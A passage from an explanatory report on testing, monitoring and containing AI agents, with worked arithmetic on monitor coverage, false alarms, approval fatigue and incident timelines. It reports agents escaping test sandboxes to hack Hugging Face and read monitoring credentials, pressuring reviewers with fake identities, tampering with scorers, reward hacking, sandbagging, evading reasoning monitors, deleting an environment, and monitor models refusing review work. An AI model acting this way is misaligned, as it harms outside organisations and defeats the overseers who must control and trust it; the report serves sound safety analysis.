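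The sample was self-selected, and companies that have just had an embarrassing failure may be more willing to answer questions about testing. The figures also don't give the chance that any one release will fail. If each release that passed had a 2% chance of failing a customer, a company with 34 releases a year would have about a 50% chance of at least one such failure and about a 15% chance of more than one. The survey's figure for more than one was 25%, which suggests that failures are concentrated in companies that release more often or test less well.

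Many of these companies nevertheless plan to rely more on their tests. About a third already release low-risk agents after automated evaluation alone, without human approval, and another third are working to allow this within twelve months. Only about a quarter check the quality of their agents' work in real time, so many would learn that a test was misleading only when a customer complained.

### Evidence that a test predicts use

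To check whether a test predicts how an agent performs in use, a developer has to record its predictions before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. It could write down how often it expects the agent to succeed at each kind of job, then draw a random sample of real jobs after release. Experts who don't know the predictions would judge whether each job was done well enough to use. With 400 jobs, they could estimate the overall success rate to within about five percentage points.

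The developer should weight its predictions by how often customers request each kind of job. Otherwise an accurate test could look wrong just because customers ask for more coding and less monitoring than the test contained. If the weighted prediction is still wrong, likely causes include a faulty grader, missing requirements, and tools or data that differ from those in the test.

One accurate prediction could be luck. It would be stronger evidence if versions of an agent that score higher in the test also did better in use. If five versions were ranked by test score and by performance in use, the two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times. The developer would have to keep the test tasks out of training. It would also have to repeat the comparison as models and scaffolds change, because a test that predicted how last year's agents behaved may not predict how the next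 ones will.

Replaying real jobs would help separate the possible causes of a gap between test results and behaviour in use. With customers' permission, a developer could save the files and web pages from a job and give the agent the same work as a test. If the agent behaves worse with customers than in the replays, it may be recognising the test, or the saved copy may leave out something important. If it behaves the same in both but the experts and the grader disagree about the result, the grader needs fixing.

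A single failed job doesn't prove that the test was wrong, because an agent expected to succeed 95% of the time should fail one job in 20. A sample of 400 jobs is also too small to measure rare harms. If a harm occurs in 0.3% of jobs, the sample would contain about one case, and the experts might not recognise it. To find out how often such harms happen, a developer has to inspect far more of its agents' work.

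## How are agents monitored while they run?

An agent that does a million jobs a day produces too much work for people to read in full, so software called a monitor scans it and selects what people review. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of three ways to check whether a model behaves as intended, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

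### One action, from the log to a person

For example, if an agent assigned to fix a login fault opens the payroll file instead, the scaffold logs the time, the tool, the file name, the result and, if available, the agent's reasoning just before the action. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, because every later step depends on the log.

The monitoring system first checks the entry against simple rules. One rule might flag any file in a folder called "payroll". Rules take almost no computing power and give the same answer every time, but this one would miss a copy of the file in a folder with another name, and it would flag an agent whose job is to run the payroll.

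A language model then reviews actions that the rules can't classify. It compares each action with the customer's instructions, and might give this one a suspicion score of 85 out of 100, since repairing a login doesn't require salary data. If the model also had the agent's reasoning, the score might fall to 40 if the agent wrote that it was looking for a test user's name, or rise to 98 if it wrote that it was looking for passwords.

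The system ranks alerts by how likely each one is to be real and how much harm the behavior could cause. A 40% chance that an agent is copying salary data probably deserves attention before a 90% chance that it skipped a test. A person then reads the flagged passage and enough of the surrounding transcript to decide whether something is wrong.

Judging one action at a time doesn't work well on long jobs. Reading a customer list, writing a summary and sending an email are all ordinary actions, but together they can send private data to a stranger. OpenAI had this problem with the long-running model whose internal use it had to pause. OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

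Reading whole sequences of actions takes a lot of compute. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions of 1,000 tokens each, or one million tokens in total. A monitor that rereads everything after each action reads about 500 million tokens, unless it can reuse earlier work. Checking after every 50 actions cuts this to about 10 million, but the agent can then take up to 49 more actions after a harmful one before the monitor checks again.

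### Checks before and after an action

A monitor can make the agent wait for a verdict, or let it carry on and check the work later.

| Check | Delay | Main cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, before the action | Almost none | Writing and updating the rules | Actions that someone thought to forbid |
| Model, before the action | Seconds for each action | Computing power and a slower agent | Actions that look harmful when they are proposed |
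| Person, before the action | Minutes or hours | Staff or user time | Harm that the person recognises |
| Model, during the run | Minutes to an hour | Computing power and staff on call | Later steps of the same run |
| Review, after the run | Days or weeks | Computing power and expert time | Repeats in future runs |

Only a check made before an email is sent can stop it, but the agent has to wait for each check. In a run of 200 actions, checking every action adds nearly seven minutes if a model takes two seconds for each, or 100 minutes if a person takes 30 seconds.

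False alarms also add up over a long run. A check that stops one harmless action in a thousand would interrupt about 18% of 200-action runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. To interrupt only one run in a thousand, it would have to make no more than one such mistake in 200,000 actions.

Reserving the slow checks for actions that nobody can undo therefore saves time. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, a run of 200 actions would contain one or two of these, and a person could approve them in about a minute. The weak point is that the system has to identify the irreversible actions in advance.

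Checks run after an agent acts can use evidence that didn't exist at the time. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model uses users' responses to assess whether the agent did something wrong. For example, a user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" may be pointing out a failure that no existing rule covers. Because the method depends on users noticing the problem, it will be better at detecting a missing file than a leak they can't see.

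### Four numbers that describe a monitor

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor actually inspects. The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, out of those it inspects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake, and the delay is the time from the harmful action to the alert. (A session here is one job from start to finish.)

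A monitor prevents harm only if it inspects the session, recognises the problem and raises the alert in time. If c is coverage, d is the detection rate and s is the share of detected cases in which the alert comes early enough to act on, then

share of harmful sessions stopped = c × d × s

If a monitor covers 94% of sessions, detects 95% of the harmful ones it covers, and alerts people in time in 60% of those cases, they could stop about 54% of harmful sessions. In this example, faster alerts would help far more than a more accurate monitor.

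The formula assumes that harmful sessions are as likely to be inspected as any others. If an agent behaves worse in unmonitored sessions, coverage can matter much more than the formula implies. Evaluation awareness makes tests misleading, but it does little harm when a monitor covers everything, because an agent that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched will then always behave well.

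Figures on how much agent activity is monitored are hard to get. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates for OpenAI's internal agents. About 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, compared with 75% to 94% of traffic from agents that used another OpenAI interface and models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. METR warned that even this range was very uncertain.

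If a monitor covers none of an agent's activity, the other three numbers don't matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor of the models' reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI believes the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company responsible made that judgment in hindsight, but a day would have been long enough even for a slow monitor.

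### A million sessions a day

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. The monitor covers all of them, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises

10 × 0.95 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9.5 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010 alerts

Fewer than 1% of these alerts are real. At ten minutes each, they take about 168 hours to review, or a full day's work for 21 people. The company would need about 29 employees to do this seven days a week. If they all worked the same shift, an alert raised just after they went home would wait 16 hours.

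The work would also be dull, because each reviewer would check 48 alerts a day and see a real one only about every other day. After dismissing a hundred false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a real alert too quickly, and the company would then catch less than the monitor's 95%.

The monitor in this example is already very accurate, but there are 100,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one. If π is the share of sessions that are harmful and a is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

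dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π))

When π is tiny, this is roughly dπ/a. Raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% would hardly change it, while cutting the false-alarm rate a to a tenth would make it almost ten times as large.

A second automated stage does this by rereading only the sessions that the first stage flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. The first row of the table has no second stage, and the other rows show different two-stage setups.

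| Set-up | Alerts for people per day | Share that are real | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 1,010 | 0.9% | 9.5 | 21 |
| Second stage added | 29 | 30% | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Looser first stage (99% detection, 1% false alarms) | 209 | 4% | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Original first stage, more cautious second stage (keeps 98% of real alerts, 10% of false ones) | 109 | 9% | 9.3 | 2.3 |

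The second stage cuts the number of reviewers needed from 21 to less than one, but misses about one more harmful session a day. To catch most of those missed sessions, the company should make the second stage more cautious about discarding alerts. Loosening the first stage instead would catch fewer harmful sessions, because the second stage would still discard 10% of the real alerts, and would require nearly twice as many reviewers.

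The second stage can be slow and thorough because it reads about a thousand sessions instead of a million. At a dollar per session, it would cost about $1,000 a day, compared with $1 million a day if it ran on every session.

All of this assumes that the two stages make errors independently. If they use similar models and read the same text, the second will probably flag the same innocent sessions as the first. The second stage would then remove far fewer than 98% of the false alarms.

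### How accurate are real monitors?

In the best public test, real monitors do much worse than a 0.1% false-alarm rate. METR had people label transcripts of agents that cheated ("reward hacking") or deliberately underperformed, then checked whether AI models could find the same cases. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the deliberate underperformance.

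If ten of a million sessions a day were harmful, a monitor that caught 80% of them and falsely flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 50,000 alerts, only eight of them real. Reading those alerts would take more than 1,000 reviewers. Hall and Thompson therefore conclude that the models they tried are not suitable where catching nearly every case is very important.

The same monitor can be useful when bad behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. If half of all runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 95% of its alerts are correct. A developer could use it to throw out bad training runs but not to find one rogue session among 100,000.

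An imperfect monitor can also estimate how common a behaviour is, even if nobody knows which alerts are real. If it flags a share f of all sessions, then

π = (f − a) / (d − a)

If a monitor catches 80% of the sessions in which a behaviour occurs, wrongly flags 5% of the others (the false-alarm rate), and flags 6.5% of sessions overall, the behaviour's true rate is about 2%. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead, the estimate would be 3.3%. This method works for behaviour that occurs in several per cent of sessions, but is useless for behaviour that occurs in ten sessions per million.

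A monitor's detection rate is hard to measure for rare harms. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful session every two days. If experts read 10,000 unflagged sessions a day, the company would expect to find one of these misses about every 200 days. It therefore has to test the monitor on known cases, such as past incidents or attacks staged by its own staff. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 staged attacks, its true detection rate on similar attacks is probably between 89% and 98%, but its rate on real attacks could be quite different.

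METR itself had to rely on AI reviewers when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and many ran to millions of tokens. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models for this, or about $300 per transcript. METR warned that the reviewing models may have made errors it didn't catch, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A monitor that does this would be least reliable when the agent gives a convincing justification for its actions.

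Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. A different prompt could probably have prevented this, but a company that switches its monitor to a new model should still check for refusals, since each one lowers coverage.

Some researchers want outsiders to work inside AI companies and test their monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out six claims that a developer should be able to defend. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent acting on its own against the developer's wishes, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The third claim is open to doubt because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the faults of the agent it is watching.

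### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in stages during 2026. Before the Hugging Face incident, it focused monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says that monitoring did not then apply to every training run and every use of a model with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools inside the company.

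The system works roughly like the two-stage example but has four stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 uses activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside the model as it works. Layer 1 is a model that reviews what the probes escalate, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. People respond to the cases that remain.

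If the first detector uses little compute, it can check every token. But even if it wrongly fired on only one token in a million, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 63% of million-token runs. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share would be lower, but the later layers are clearly necessary.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. In a hypothetical example, probes add 1%. A reviewing model uses as much computing power as the original session but reads only one session in ten, which adds 10%. An investigator uses ten times as much as the original session but examines only one in 200, which adds 5% and brings the total to 16%. If the reviewer read every session, monitoring would use more computing power than the sessions themselves.

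The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process can therefore take about an hour, which would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face incident if OpenAI is right that there was a day's warning. It would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

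OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. It replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to those incidents, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has been tuning it since to interrupt users less.

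In October 2026, outside testers and OpenAI reported gaps in the company's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI extended monitoring to customers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring now covers all outside use of Astra with tools, through a system that parallels the internal one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents monitoring alongside sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, and safeguards that block actions.

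### Anthropic's transcripts and what customers can see

According to Goodfire, an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved retrospectively checking 481 million transcripts. Even if each was only 2,000 tokens long, one person reading full-time would need about 24,000 years to read them all. Only automated review can search that much material, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts, people would still have 481,000 false alarms to deal with.

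Searching old transcripts can show how often something has happened and find incidents that nobody noticed, but it comes too late to stop them. It also depends on which records the developer holds. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so a monitor on its side could judge each request but would have trouble following a long job from start to finish.

A customer that runs the scaffold itself can log every tool call, because its own software carries them out. It can also log the instructions, results, approvals and model version. Someone who uses a hosted agent such as a Dot depends on what the developer chooses to display. OpenAI gave staff who used its long-running model better ways to inspect a session, review the actions taken and see when the monitor stepped in. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

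Users often know things that the developer monitoring an agent can't. For example, OpenAI can't know that a small firm allows its bookkeeper, but not its web designer, to open the payroll file. A firm that wants to enforce that rule has to write it down and check that it is followed. An agent built on a downloaded open-weight model has only the monitoring its owner sets up.

There is no settled way yet to monitor agents well while they run. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and a literature review. It reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI systems in production* concludes from the report that there are no validated methods, agreed measures or standard processes, although EU law is starting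 to require some systems to be monitored after release. Without agreed measures, one developer's 95% detection rate may not be comparable with another's.

NIST's report also covers more than misbehaviour. *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists its six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. If a shopping agent keeps ordering the wrong size, that is a functionality failure, and a monitor that checks only for hacking and deception would miss it.

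### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can often make sense of an otherwise ambiguous action, and can sometimes spot the action before it happens. In one transcript from METR's collection, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the program that scored its work, and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every answer as correct. Every model that Hall and Thompson asked to review the case recognised it as cheating.

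Monitoring a model's written reasoning works as long as the model needs to write down its thinking and does so honestly. A stronger model can do more before it writes anything, just as a good chess player sees a simple move without working through it. And if developers penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

The first condition shows signs of weakening. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence of weakening also comes largely from tests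 in which Astra was following instructions, and Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests.

But some of that evidence depends on monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 90% of these cases, it would flag 0.9% of Sol's tasks. If it flagged 0.45% of Astra's tasks, Astra would have misbehaved half as often as Sol at the same detection rate, but three-quarters as often if the monitor caught only 60% of Astra's cases. Fewer flags could therefore result from better behaviour or from a less informative chain of thought, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect.

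Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the news site Transformer that the ability to monitor reasoning is a core part of the company's strategy and "has no good substitute now".

### Reading what the model computes

The best candidate for a substitute is to look inside the model. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Goodfire, which sells tools for reading them, built its probe from simple examples of code with and without cheating. It averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

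v = average activation when cheating − average activation when honest

During a new run, the probe multiplies the model's current activations by the matching numbers in v and adds up the results. A high total means the model's internal state resembles the cheating examples. The probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself, so it can run all the time.

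Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that reasoning monitors missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond the examples used to build them. This advantage matters most when a model writes down less of what it is doing. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so customers of a closed model such as Astra can't run their own. A probe for cheating may also be triggered when a model is only reading about cheating, which is another reason to have a slower reviewer check its alerts.

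Other methods are designed to give more than a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, so a monitor of its written reasoning would have had nothing to flag. However, training rewards only the reconstruction, so a description can sound convincing and still be wrong. The researchers therefore used other methods to check their findings.

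Henry argues that investigators of the Hugging Face incident should have had evidence from the model's activations. They worked mainly from what the agents had written, and as far as the public reports show, nobody read the main model's activations during the incident. Afterwards, METR had no access to the model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had none either. Henry also cites a December 2025 warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing methods struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. OpenAI's use of probes as a first layer is sensible given that warning, because a probe only has to pick out the sessions that need closer review.

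## How can an agent be limited, stopped, or its actions undone?

A monitor's alert can prevent harm only if a person or a program acts on it. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents taking a hacking test. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

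People can limit an agent before it acts, stop it while it works, or repair the damage afterwards. This table lists the methods in roughly the order they take effect.

| Means | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Whoever sets up the agent | At once, on every action | Harm done with the access the agent has |
| Isolated environment | Developer, tester or customer | At once | Anything that gets out |
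| Spending and rate limits | Customer, or the bank or service the agent uses | When the agent reaches the limit | Whatever it did below the limit |
| Human approval | User or employer | Seconds to hours per request | Actions approved by mistake |
| Staged release | Developer | Days to weeks | Harm to the first users |
| Pausing a run | User, developer or an automatic monitor | Seconds, once someone decides | Everything the agent has already done |
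| Revoking credentials | Owner of the account | Minutes, if the owner knows which ones | Copied data and sent messages |
| Shutting down an account or model | Company that hosts the model | Minutes for an account, days for every copy of a model | Copies that other people hold |
| Restoring an earlier state | Whoever has a backup | Minutes to days | Effects outside the backed-up system |

### Permissions, and the outage at Amazon

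The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it only the access it needs. An agent that repairs a login page needs the login code, and perhaps a test account, but not the payroll records. Ordinary access controls enforce this on every action, so nobody has to notice a problem while the agent works. They don't help if the agent inherits all the access of the person who started it.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that in mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a cost calculator for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for 13 hours. Deleting the environment probably took very little of that time, and restoring the service took the rest.

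An Amazon spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that the Kiro coding tool asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools got the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they usually would.

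Both explanations can be true. Tighter access controls would have prevented the deletion, and a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But Kiro chose to delete the environment, and a careful engineer might have chosen differently.

The scale of the AWS incident is also disputed. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls it a regional outage. Amazon says it affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the company objects to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

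### Isolated environments, and Anthropic's four break-ins

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a computer, usually a simulated one, with no open route to anything outside. An agent can have wide powers inside it because whoever runs the sandbox can delete it afterwards. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped theirs through an internal service meant for installing software. Anthropic's agents had internet access the company didn't know about.

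Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet, and it broke into real organisations. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

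Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on July 27, and neither of the two it reached had detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

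The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 4% chance of finding one. Monitoring every run as it happened would have given Anthropic time to step in, because the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The companies' accounts of the cause differ a little. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. OpenAI disclosed a similar case with Irregular in August. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the internet access was meant to make the tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the connection was deliberate, and the mistake was telling the model it had no internet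 access.

Anthropic has also changed its view of Claude's role. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), because Claude had reasoned that everything it found was part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

To check those beliefs, researchers edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points partway through a transcript. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site. When the researchers made it clearer that the site was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had stopped its attack unprompted after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns,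 so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is very likely true, since the models used a connection that was already open and didn't have to break out.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit caps the loss from mistakes that nobody notices. The average purchase through Meta's Muse is over $200, so a limit of $500 a day would stop the agent after about two purchases. The owner of the bank account can set the limit without knowing how the agent works.

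A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute, the agent would have deleted about 170 files in that time. Deleting all 48,000 would have taken eight hours, and the owner would probably have noticed before then.

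Rate limits don't help when a single action does all the damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that wiped a database in nine seconds. An agent that acts every three seconds would take only three actions in that time, too few for any sensible rate limit to block.

Limiting how long an agent may work on a task also seems to reduce misbehaviour. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents that reasoned more were more likely to communicate with other agents without authorisation. Many of them had impossible or nearly impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

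However, a tester who cuts the token budget will underestimate what the agent can do. The tester would lose less information by letting the agent report that a task is impossible and end the run. In Anthropic's January incident, the version of Opus 4.6 involved broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

### Seven hundred actions

Suppose an agent acts every three seconds. Someone notices a problem after 30 minutes and stops the agent five minutes later. The number of actions it has taken by then is

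(time to notice + time to stop) / time per action = (1,800 + 300) / 3 = 700

Noticing a problem twice as fast would prevent 300 actions, compared with 50 for stopping the agent twice as fast. Even if someone noticed after one minute and stopped the agent a minute later, it would already have taken 40 actions.

If 1% of the 700 actions are irreversible, that makes seven. Anthropic found a similar share, 0.8%, in its sample of tool calls. A monitor can review the other 693 after they run, because someone can still reverse them. A person must review the seven before they run, so the scaffold holds each one until it is approved.

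At 30 seconds per decision, seven approvals take three and a half minutes. Approving all 700 actions would take nearly six hours, though the agent does them in 35 minutes.

Choosing the right seven is the hard part. If the software wrongly treats 2% of the reversible actions as irreversible, it asks about 14 more, so only a third of its requests are necessary. If it misses one of the seven, the agent carries out that action without asking anyone. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts the software doesn't have, such as whether there is a backup of a folder the agent is about to delete.

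### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests may start to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Seven requests in 35 minutes is 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user at that rate will see a harmful one about every two working weeks, and someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time.

Running several agents at once makes this much worse. With 20 agents, a request arrives every 15 seconds, which is less time than it takes to decide on one.

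The closest thing to a measurement of approval fatigue is Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. Fatigue would produce that pattern, but so would growing, well-founded trust in the agent. The figures also leave out people who keep manual approval on but click "yes" every time. An employer could measure careless approval directly by mixing a few harmless but clearly wrong requests with real ones and counting how many its staff approve. It could then adjust the number of requests until staff caught most of the wrong ones.

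Agents may also try to influence the person who approves their actions. In a test run by the UK's AISI in July, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agent created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who reviews changes. The volunteer refused. In the Hugging Face break-in, an agent paused, unsure whether it was allowed to run some code, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An approval can be trusted only if it arrives through a channel that agents can't write to.

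A second model can screen an agent's requests so that people have fewer to review. In OpenAI's Codex, auto-review mode has a model check actions that need extra permissions, then either block them or ask the user. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary tests in which this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI replayed. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents.

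A reviewing model can be misled too. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This is a reason to show the reviewer the proposed action separately from the agent's justification.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can also limit harm by releasing a new agent, or a new capability, to a small group first. OpenAI limited Dots to its more expensive plan for nine weeks, though it cited computing costs as one reason.

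Suppose an agent does something harmful in one job in 10,000, and each user gives it one job a day. The developer needs about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A thousand users would take a month to give the agent that many jobs, and 2.5 million users would take less than 20 minutes. In both cases, an average of three of those jobs would be harmful.

The difference comes from how long the developer takes to react. If the developer withdraws the agent a week after the first harmful job, the small group suffers about 0.7 more harmful jobs in that time, and the large group about 1,750. A staged release therefore helps most when complaints are slow to arrive or a problem is hard to diagnose, and would help much less if the developer could detect and fix every problem within minutes.

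In a staged release, the first users also have to resemble the later ones. Subscribers who pay $100 a month may watch their agents more closely, or give them different work, than people who pay $20. One remedy is to add the agent's powers in stages as well as its users, for example by letting it read email for a month before it can send any.

None of this would have prevented the 2026 break-ins. The main model behind the Hugging Face case was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. The harm happened during tests, before the first stage of any release.

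### Pausing a run: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Pausing takes seconds once somebody decides to do it. OpenAI's technical report shows how long that decision can take.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this, but its importance doesn't reach the leaders of the later response |
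| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity overloads an internal service | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents regain internet access | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and removes them, and goes public on July 16 |
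| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Agents have gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocks the test, informs Hugging Face and goes public |

Hugging Face noticed the agents first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches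 a person within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure of the case that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team did find the agents inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already stopped them on its own systems and published an account.

On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. At one action every three seconds, a single agent could take 6,680 actions in that time. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert.

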